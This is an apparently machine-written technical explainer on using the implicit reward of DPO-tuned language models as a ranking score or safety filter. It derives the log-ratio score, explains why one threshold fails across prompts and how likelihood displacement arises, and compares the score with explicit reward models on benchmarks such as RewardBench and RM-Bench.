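# Using the implicit reward of preference-tuned language models as a detector or classifier

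## The log-ratio score and how it is computed

Developers of chat models usually end training with preference tuning. People, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. The implicit reward measures how much this tuning changed the probability of a given text. It is a positive constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the same model before tuning. The score is positive if tuning made the text more probable and negative if it made the text less probable.

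The idea goes back to *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The paper mainly aimed to simplify preference tuning, and its method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), became very widely used. The scoring function was a by-product. Researchers have since tried using it to judge answers, filter unsafe or machine-written text, and gauge confidence. They call the tuned model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the model it started from the reference model.

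### Probabilities, preferences and reward models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) write the probability of a whole response as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. This is usually written π(y|x), where π is the model, x the prompt and y the response. Such products quickly become tiny, so programmers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A response with a log-probability of −42 has a probability of about six in ten billion billion. Such a low value doesn't mean the response is bad, because any particular paragraph is very improbable and each additional token can only lower the total.

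The raw material of preference tuning is the preference pair: one prompt with two responses, of which an annotator has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. To turn these verdicts into scores, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which, on a different scale, also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that

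P(response 1 beats response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference tuning, points out that only the difference counts: adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference where it was. The derivation of the implicit reward turns on that fact.

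The standard way to score new text is to train an explicit reward model. Developers add a linear layer to a copy of a language model. This layer computes a single number, r, from the network's internal state, usually at the last token of the response. They train the network on preference pairs to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a loss that falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. According to Lambert, most practitioners go through the data only once to avoid overfitting. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

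### From the training objective to the score

That further stage has a precise objective, and the implicit reward comes out of solving it. The policy should earn as much reward as possible without straying too far from the reference model:

maximise over π:  E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x and over responses y drawn from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The positive constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference model, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to it.

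Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on the subject, goes through the algebra line by line. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they merge into one average, of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. And since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

minimise over π:  E[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

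This is nearly another KL divergence, between the policy and a version of the reference model in which reward has reweighted each response. The trouble is that the reweighted probabilities do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total repairs this. The total is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over all possible responses y

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but the choice of policy does not affect it. It therefore adds only a constant to the quantity under minimisation. What remains is a true KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, a result that mathematicians know as Gibbs' inequality. So the best policy is

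π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the ideal tuned model is the old model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. As a recipe this is of little direct use. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that computing Z(x) would mean enumerating every possible response. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

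r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who holds the two models can compute the first term. The second is still out of reach, but it has the same value for every response to a given prompt, and Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences. Subtracting the reward of one response from the reward of another therefore removes Z(x) altogether:

margin = β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

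P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(margin)

A toy case with only two possible responses shows the cancellation. The reference model gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2, their true rewards are 0 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The scaling factors are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, so the reweighted values are 0.80 and 1.48. Their sum, Z, is 2.28, and dividing by it gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. Multiplying the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities by β gives −0.08 for A and 0.12 for B. The gap of 0.2 matches the gap in true rewards, but each score is below its true reward by β log Z, or 0.08. This offset doesn't affect comparisons within one prompt but may affect those across prompts.

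DPO uses the same equation to train a policy. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, and training adjusts it to minimise −log σ(margin), with the chosen response as y₁ and the rejected one as y₂. This is the loss of an explicit reward model with log-ratios in place of the linear layer's output. On the first step every log-ratio is zero and every pair gets a probability of 0.5, so the score carries no information before training on the pairs. Lambert derives the gradient, in which each pair pushes the log-probability of its chosen response up and that of its rejected response down, with a strength proportional to σ(−margin). The push is therefore strong for pairs that the current score orders badly wrong and close to zero for pairs that it already separates well.

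The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPO still involves reward modelling, though it is often described as doing without a reward model, because the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model takes the reward model's place. Razin and colleagues define this implicit reward as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), omitting the Z(x) term, which is the form used as a score. They stress that it is very similar to an explicit reward model. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss, differing only in how they compute the reward. That difference is enough to make their accuracy on new text diverge.

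### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two responses with the following log-probabilities, and β is 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues.

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42.0 | −45.0 | +3.0 | +0.30 |
| Rejected | −38.0 | −36.5 | −1.5 | −0.15 |

The margin is 0.30 − (−0.15) = 0.45, and σ(0.45) is about 0.61. The chosen response therefore scores higher, with an implied probability of about 61% that it is the better one.

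Ranking the two responses by the policy's raw probability would pick the wrong one. The rejected response has a log-probability of −38.0 and the chosen one −42.0, so the rejected response is still about 55 times as probable. The log-ratio ranks them correctly because the rejected response's lead was even larger under the reference model, about 4,900 to 1, and tuning cut it by a factor of 90. The rejected response may be shorter or made of stock phrases. Either would raise its probability under both models, and dividing by the reference model's probability removes the shared effect.

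*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that DPO raises the log-odds of the preferred response relative to the log-odds under the reference model. Without the reference term, a preference loss could reward responses just because they were likely from the start. Because the score is relative to the reference model, it can rank a pair correctly even when the tuned model is still far more likely to produce the worse response.

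### Ranking, filtering and confidence

In the example, the score ranked the responses and assigned a probability to that ranking. Filtering, where a single text is accepted or rejected, would be a third use. Each use needs its own evaluation measure, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public benchmark that uses this measure. Each pair has a human-verified better answer, such as working code against the same code with a bug, so a perfect scorer would reach 100%. Older collections of human preferences, such as Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, have a ceiling of between 60 and 70% because the annotators often disagreed.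 An accuracy of 65% can therefore be close to the best possible on these older collections but poor on RewardBench.

Lambert and colleagues describe chat systems in which a small reward model permits or blocks everything a larger model writes. Such a filter has no second response to compare, so its operator must choose a score threshold. A stricter threshold lets less bad text through but blocks more good text. The standard summary over all thresholds is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If the positives are unsafe texts and they tend to score low, the analyst flips the score's sign first.

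AUROC resembles ranking accuracy, but the two texts in each comparison generally answer different prompts, so Z(x) does not cancel. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models under realistic disturbances, cancels Z(x) only between responses to the same prompt. AUROC also does not depend on how rare the target is. If 10 of 1,000 texts are unsafe, a threshold that catches 90% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones will catch 9 unsafe texts and raise about 50 false alarms, so most of the flagged texts will be safe.

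The score's remaining use is to express confidence. Xiao and colleagues interpret the sigmoid of a reward difference as the model's confidence that the chosen response is the preferred one. This interpretation is justified only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it implies match how often it is right. To check this, one collects all the pairs with an implied probability close to 0.61 and counts how often the favoured response is the preferred one. This should happen about 61% of the time, and the same match should hold at other probabilities, such as 0.7 and 0.9.

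Ranking accuracy cannot detect this kind of failure. Multiplying every score by ten changes the 0.61 in the worked example to 0.99, but it preserves the order of every pair, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same. The value of β therefore affects the implied probabilities but not the ranking. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β as the coefficient that maps log-ratios to units of reward. Someone who scores text with a released model without knowing the β used in training can still rank responses, but has no good reason to trust the implied probabilities.

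### What the score takes to run

A policy trained with DPO can serve as a scorer without further training, which makes the approach appealing in practice. To score a response, one feeds the prompt and response through the policy and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, does the same with the reference model, subtracts the second sum from the first, and multiplies the difference by β. Neither model has to generate anything. When Lambert and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they found more DPO-tuned models in circulation than explicit reward models, and attributed this to the method's simplicity. DPO training is also lighter than classic RLHF, since by Xiao and colleagues' count it keeps two models in memory at once instead of four.

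Scoring a text, however, usually takes more computation with the log-ratio than with an explicit reward model. An explicit reward model is one network and can be small; the smallest in *RewardBench* has 400 million parameters. The log-ratio needs two networks, each normally as large as the policy, so a 70-billion-parameter chat model normally requires a second 70-billion-parameter model for the denominator. Running the two one after the other saves memory but not computation. The scorer also needs the probability of every token in a text that somebody else may have written, which a commercial service that returns only generated text does not provide.

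The reference model should be the exact model from which preference tuning began. For a chat model, this is usually a version already trained to follow instructions. If the raw pretrained model is used instead, the ratio also includes the effects of instruction training, and the derivation no longer applies. For their main results, Lambert and colleagues evaluated DPO-tuned models only where the reference model was available.

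A common fallback is the reference-free score. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark of reward models, sets the reference probability to 1 when the reference model is unavailable, and *Reward Auditor* does the same. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the score becomes β times the policy's log-probability. In the worked example, this gives −4.2 for the chosen response and −3.8 for the rejected one. The rejected response now scores higher, and the implied probability that the chosen response is better falls from 0.61 to 0.40.

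Some policies are trained without a reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of SimPO, a variant of DPO whose reward is a response's average log-probability per token. That average is the natural score for a SimPO policy, since it requires only the policy itself and does not penalise a response merely for being long.

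## What the mathematics guarantees and where it stops

Z(x) cancels because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes no predicted preference. For the same reason, no amount of preference data can reveal that constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy, because exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the weight of every response and Z(x), and so cancels.

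The paper then proves that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), assuming that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives a member of this form, where π is the optimal policy for that reward. If two policies π and π′ both gave such members, their rewards would differ by some f(x), so π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) must be zero and the policies are the same.

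The log-ratio can therefore express any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can express. If the policy is optimal, the log-ratio also ranks the responses to a single prompt exactly as the true reward does. The theorem does not guarantee this for responses to different prompts.

### Why one threshold cannot serve every prompt

The table shows three prompts with two possible responses each, at β = 1. The policy is optimal in all three cases.

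| Prompt | True reward | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.961 | +0.065 |
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.039 | −0.935 |
| B | −2 | 0.9 | 0.961 | +0.065 |
| B | −3 | 0.1 | 0.039 | −0.935 |
| C | −2 | 0.1 | 0.232 | +0.841 |
| C | −3 | 0.9 | 0.768 | −0.159 |

For prompt A, Z is 0.9 × e + 0.1 × 1, or about 2.55, and its logarithm is 0.935. Subtracting this logarithm from the true rewards gives the log-ratios. Prompt B has the same reference probabilities, but both rewards are 3 lower. Log Z is also 3 lower, so the log-ratios are the same. If A is a cookery question and B asks for help poisoning someone, the less harmful of B's two harmful answers gets the same score as a good recipe.

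Prompt C is a worse case than B. It has the same rewards, but the reference model usually gives the worse of the two answers. The other answer is still harmful, yet tuning more than doubles its probability. This gives it an implicit reward of +0.841, far above that of the good answer to A. Any threshold low enough to accept the good answer to A also accepts this one.

The term β log Z(x) is a kind of average of the reward over everything the reference model might say to the prompt, with extra weight on the highest-reward responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* identifies it with the soft value function from reinforcement learning. The implicit reward therefore measures how much better a response is than the reference model's usual output for that prompt, whereas a safety filter has to detect whether the response is acceptable at all. Because probabilities sum to 1, unless every response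 to a prompt scores zero, at least one scores above zero and at least one below, even if all the responses are harmful or all are fine.

More computing power would not recover the offset, because the two models do not contain that information. Putting the implicit reward into the formula for Z(x) gives the sum of π_ref · (π/π_ref). This is the sum of the policy's probabilities, so it is always 1. Same-prompt pairs also lack this information, so an explicit reward model trained on them cannot learn the offset either, though its scores need not make the sum equal 1 for each prompt.

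One way to address this is to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the theory allows such comparisons and that, when rewards follow a normal distribution, they have larger reward gaps on average than same-prompt comparisons and so yield more reliable labels. These labels would put different prompts on a common scale for an explicit reward model. A log-ratio alone could not fully fit them, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1 for every prompt, so it would need a separate learned term for the prompt. Even then, the threshold would vary with text length, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens.

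### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The same arithmetic shows that every language model is "secretly a reward model", so the claim is weaker than it sounds. For any two language models, if one is called the policy and the other the reference model, and the reward is defined as β times their log-ratio, then Z(x) is 1 and the formula for the optimal policy returns the policy itself. Every policy is therefore optimal for its own log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. This holds even for a model that was fine-tuned without preference data or damaged by a programming error, so having an implicit reward isn't evidence that the reward matches what people prefer.

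Any such evidence has to come from the training labels and from two assumptions about them. The first is that the labels fit a Bradley–Terry model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of this. A reward exists only if the log-odds of the preferences add up to zero around every cycle of responses. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the log-odds are about 1 each, so the log-odds of A over C must be about 2, which means 88% prefer A to C. If people are instead evenly split between A and C, no set of scores fits. Training still returns compromise scores, which can reverse the order that people would give on reflection.

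The other assumption is that the labels reflect what people value, and passing the cycle test does not establish this. Annotators may favour familiar formats or short answers without much thought. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, and the habit decides the ranking of a pair whenever it outweighs the difference in quality that annotators noticed. The data alone cannot separate the habit from the quality they noticed. Explicit reward models are equally affected because the problem is in the labels.

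### Short of the optimum, or with the wrong reference model

The guarantee of correct ranking within a prompt applies to the optimal policy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out what that optimum looks like for a single pair. If α is the true share of people who prefer the chosen response, then

π(chosen) / π(rejected) = [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)] · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

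Taking logarithms and multiplying by β shows that the score margin equals log(α / (1 − α)). If nine people in ten agree on a pair, its margin should be 2.20, and if six in ten agree, it should be 0.41. At the optimum, the score would therefore measure the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

Most preference datasets, however, give only one verdict per pair, so the observed α is 1 and the formula puts the margin at infinity. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The margin's final size therefore depends on when training stops, the learning rate and how far the network generalises from one pair to others. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, add that with one label per pair the loss can reach its minimum with any reference model, by driving the rejected response's probability to zero. In practice developers prevent this with early stopping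 and weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small. But the derivation of the implicit reward assumes optimisation without such constraints, so the measures that keep the score finite also weaken its link to the reward objective. An explicit reward model trained with the same loss has the same unbounded margin on its training pairs, but it has no reference model whose influence could be lost.

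Using the wrong reference model does a different kind of damage. Suppose that training began from π_ref but the scorer divides by some other model, π_alt. The score becomes

β log(π / π_alt) = β log(π / π_ref) + β log(π_ref / π_alt)

The extra term depends on the response, so it does not cancel within a pair. In the earlier worked example, the policy gave the chosen response a log-probability of −42.0 and the rejected one −38.0. If π_alt gives them −43.0 and −40.0, the log-ratios are +1.0 and +2.0, and the rejected response scores higher. Omitting the reference model is the extreme case, equivalent to using a π_alt that assigns every response the same probability. Only experiments can show how much this reduces accuracy.

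The theorem allows a developer to train with any reference model that gives every response a nonzero probability. When the model that produced the preference data was unavailable, *Direct Preference Optimization* fine-tuned another model on the chosen responses and started DPO from that substitute. The substitute then belongs in the denominator of the score.

### When both responses become less probable

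DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, and that gap can widen while both fall. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs for 1,000 passes. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 after the first pass to −308.3 at the end, while that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6, a large improvement by the measure DPO optimises.

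Converted to implicit rewards at β = 0.1, the chosen responses lost 6.1 points over that period and the rejected ones 17.8. The pairs are in the right order, but a filter that accepted anything above zero would by then reject nearly all the chosen responses. A thousand passes is far more than anyone uses in production, but the drift also occurs in less extreme runs. Lambert shows the log-probability of chosen responses falling in a DPO run on Olmo 1B. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, tracked the implicit reward directly and found that under standard DPO the reward of the chosen responses rose briefly, then declined steadily while the margin held. A threshold set at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next, even on the same prompts.

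Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. The lost probability must move to other responses, and the training loss does not control which ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two policies can make the same progress on the objective while redistributing probability in very different ways. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

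The first experiment used the simplest possible case, one prompt with single-token answers. OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the tokens that gained probability included several forms of "Yes". A model represents each token as a vector, and training on this pair pushes the output along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Their shared negative meaning largely cancels in that difference, and what remains can point towards tokens that are unrelated or even opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

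For a detector, this is more serious than a shifted threshold. "Yes" gained probability, so its log-ratio is positive, while that of "No" is strongly negative. The score would therefore rank "Yes" above "No", even though "No" was labeled as the preferred answer and "Yes" means the opposite. The theory allows ranking answers to the same prompt, but it assumes a policy that is optimal for people's actual preferences. This policy is not, and the training pair did not include "Yes".

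Razin and colleagues' main experiment did the same with safety training. They used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a separate reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

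The training was meant only to make the models refuse more often, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on the test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were mostly trained to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

The experiment measured what the models wrote and did not test them as scorers, but part of the consequence for scoring follows from arithmetic. If compliant answers to a prompt gained probability as a group and refusals lost it, at least some compliant answers have a positive log-ratio and at least some refusals have a negative one. A safety filter built on that policy would be unreliable on the prompts it was trained for, and the falling training loss would not show the problem.

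The same work introduces a score that predicts the damage, called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). It is the dot product of the two responses' summed internal vectors, minus the squared length of the chosen response's summed vector. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more probable in groups with low scores. The number of textual edits between the two responses did not predict the effect. When the researchers kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, training raised the refusal rate as intended.

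Displacement depends heavily on the data. DPO has improved general instruction following in many released models, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in that setting. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still describes the theory of displacement as partial. Anyone planning to use a policy as a scorer would benefit from checking whether its training pairs contrasted good answers with bad ones or two similar answers.

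### Two ways of ranking a pair

In a widely cited study, Chen and colleagues found that most of the chat models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, one of those datasets, four models scored between 40 and 42%. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response raised this to 53 or 54%. The optimal policy's median ranking accuracy, estimated from the formula above for a range of β values, was 93% or more without the length adjustment.

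These figures are for raw likelihood, which can rank a pair incorrectly even when the log-ratio ranks it correctly, as in the earlier worked example. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction and say they chose raw likelihood because a chat model generates text from those probabilities.

They also prove how low the loss on a pair must be for the policy's raw likelihood to rank it correctly. If the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model exceeds the preferred response's by c, the loss must be at most −log σ(βc). In the earlier worked example c was 8.5, so with β = 0.1 the loss must fall to 0.36. The log-ratio ranking is correct as soon as the loss drops below its starting value of 0.69. The example's margin of 0.45 corresponds to a loss of 0.49, so the log-ratio ranks the pair correctly but raw likelihood does not. With c = 50, which is easily possible for long responses,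 the loss would have to fall below 0.01.

Training usually stops well before the optimum on which the guarantee rests. For example, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At the point of lowest validation loss, the trained model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Yet margins had grown steadily, except on pairs that the model had gone from ranking correctly to ranking wrongly. These rankings use raw likelihood, as the reference-free score does, so the result is strong evidence against that score but only weak evidence against the log-ratio.

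### Faults in the policy that are not faults in the score

Hu and colleagues criticize the objective itself. Their proofs apply to DPO and a broad family of variants whose loss depends only on how the two responses' policy-to-reference ratios differ. Hu and colleagues compare the resulting policy with an ideal one whose probabilities match human preferences. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, the ideal policy produces the preferred response four times as often as the other.

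Their first theorem shows that when a reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, no loss in the family can improve the poor prompts without changing the ideal ones, at least when a prompt of each kind has the same split of opinion. The loss for a pair depends on the policy only through its change from the reference model, so the same preferences produce the same change. Suppose that 80% prefer the first response on both prompts and β is 1. Where the reference model is split 50:50, DPO's optimum is 80:20, which is correct. Where the reference model is already at 80:20, DPO still multiplies the odds by four, giving about 94:6.

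This is a fault in the policy, but it makes the score correct. The margin is log 4 on both prompts, and its sigmoid is 0.8, the true share of people who prefer the first response. If the policy did not change on the good prompt, as Hu and colleagues want, both responses would have a log-ratio of zero there, and the score would be a tie. Their alternative objectives, called EXPO, are designed to leave the policy unchanged on such prompts, so the raw probabilities of a policy trained with them contain more of the information about preferences than the log-ratio does.

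Ideally, a very large β would leave the policy at the reference model and a very small one would bring it to the ideal policy. In their second set of proofs, Hu and colleagues show that no loss in the family does both. With a tiny β, DPO's optimum puts all its probability on the single most preferred response. They confirmed this result with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 0.00001, DPO converged on the first response alone, while EXPO came close to the ideal proportions.

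In principle, the score remains valid here too. The ideal margin between the first two responses is log 2, about 0.69, and at DPO's optimum β times the log-ratio gap equals this margin for every β. In the extreme case, the log-ratio gap itself would be about 69,000, which no training run would reach, so there are good practical reasons to avoid scoring with policies trained with a very small β. But the collapsed policy's lack of varied output doesn't matter for scoring.

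Their tests on real data also compared generated text. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 instructions, an EXPO version of Llama 3 8B won 20.3% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 16.7% for the DPO version. Neither this result nor the proofs show how well the log-ratio orders pairs outside the training data. Measuring that requires comparing a policy with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs.

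## Comparisons on the same preference data

Comparisons of released models can mislead. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranks 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.7% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model. Both derive from Llama 3.1 8B, but their developers used different preference data, so the nine-point gap may have little to do with how each model computes its score.

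A fair comparison requires training both kinds of scorer from the same language model on the same preference pairs, then having them rank the responses in the same new pairs. Any gap in accuracy must then come from the scoring method, the training settings or chance. The settings are hard to match because the learning rate that suits one method may not suit the other.

In an early test, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit reward, using identical settings. Both methods trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same 92,858 pairs of summaries, in the same order. The explicit reward models ranked 63%, 67% and 69% of validation pairs correctly. The implicit reward did worse at all three sizes and in all four repeated runs. One suspected cause is that an explicit reward model can easily change a score through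 its linear layer, whereas DPO must change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

### The case for explicit reward models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned the settings for each method separately. They started from three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained each on one of three datasets. Arena has 22,000 pairs judged by users of a chatbot comparison site. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, has 115,000 pairs. UltraFeedback has 340,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

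Each trained model then ranked held-out pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five others: the two remaining training sets, Nectar (chat), WebGPT (answers to questions) and a collection of summaries. Lin and colleagues ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 27 runs per method. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Base model | Training data | Familiar data: implicit | Familiar data: explicit | Unfamiliar data: implicit | Unfamiliar data: explicit |
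|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
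| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On familiar data, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward perform about equally. The explicit model wins 52% of runs, and both average about 77% accuracy. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model wins over 90% of the time and leads in every row of the table. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy there is 3% lower than the explicit model's on average and 7% lower at most. Both methods lose far more than that when they move from familiar to unfamiliar data, with accuracy falling about 10 points for the explicit model and 13 for the implicit reward.

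The explicit model's advantage is less uniform on individual test sets. With Gemma-2B, it scored higher on 11 of the 15 unfamiliar tests, so the 90% figure probably counts each run's average over its five test sets. When both were trained on Arena, the implicit reward scored about one point higher than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and Nectar. When they were trained on HH-RLHF, it scored about five points lower on Nectar and Arena. Both did poorly on some tests. For example, after training on Arena, the implicit reward ranked 52.4% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly and the explicit model 54.2%.

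New datasets differ from old ones in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues tested the two shifts separately with Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles; the same group of annotators labeled preferences for both. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 judged the new pairs. The explicit reward model did better under both shifts.

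In one of their results, however, the implicit reward did better: the Gemma-2B implicit reward trained on Arena averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, and the explicit model averaged 56.3%. Most of that lead came from reasoning tasks, where the scores were 73.6% and 62.0%. With HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback as training data, the explicit model scored six or seven points higher, so the choice of training data can change which model does better.

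### The opposite result on RM-Bench

A month later, *RM-Bench* reported the reverse. The benchmark tests whether a scorer detects errors of substance when the style favours the worse response. GPT-4o wrote most of the benchmark's responses, both good and bad. For the 183 chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions. In one pair, the good answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the bad one says entanglement. For maths and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and answer keys or automatic tests identified one right and one wrong solution.

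The safety domain has 157 requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and 284 that are harmful. The scorer should score a helpful answer higher than a refusal when the request only sounds dangerous. When the request is harmful, it should score a refusal higher than an answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Every response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each good version with each bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good response is more elaborate in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the bad response is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. A scorer that always rated the more elaborate response higher would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard, for an average of about 50%, the same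 as guessing.

*RM-Bench* compared DPO policies with explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. It used the Tulu 2.5 models, which another team had trained from Tulu 2 13B, with one DPO policy and one reward model for each of four preference datasets. One of these datasets, StackExchange, contains answers from question-and-answer sites. The figures are percent accuracies averaged over the benchmark's four domains.

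| Training data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward | Reference-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

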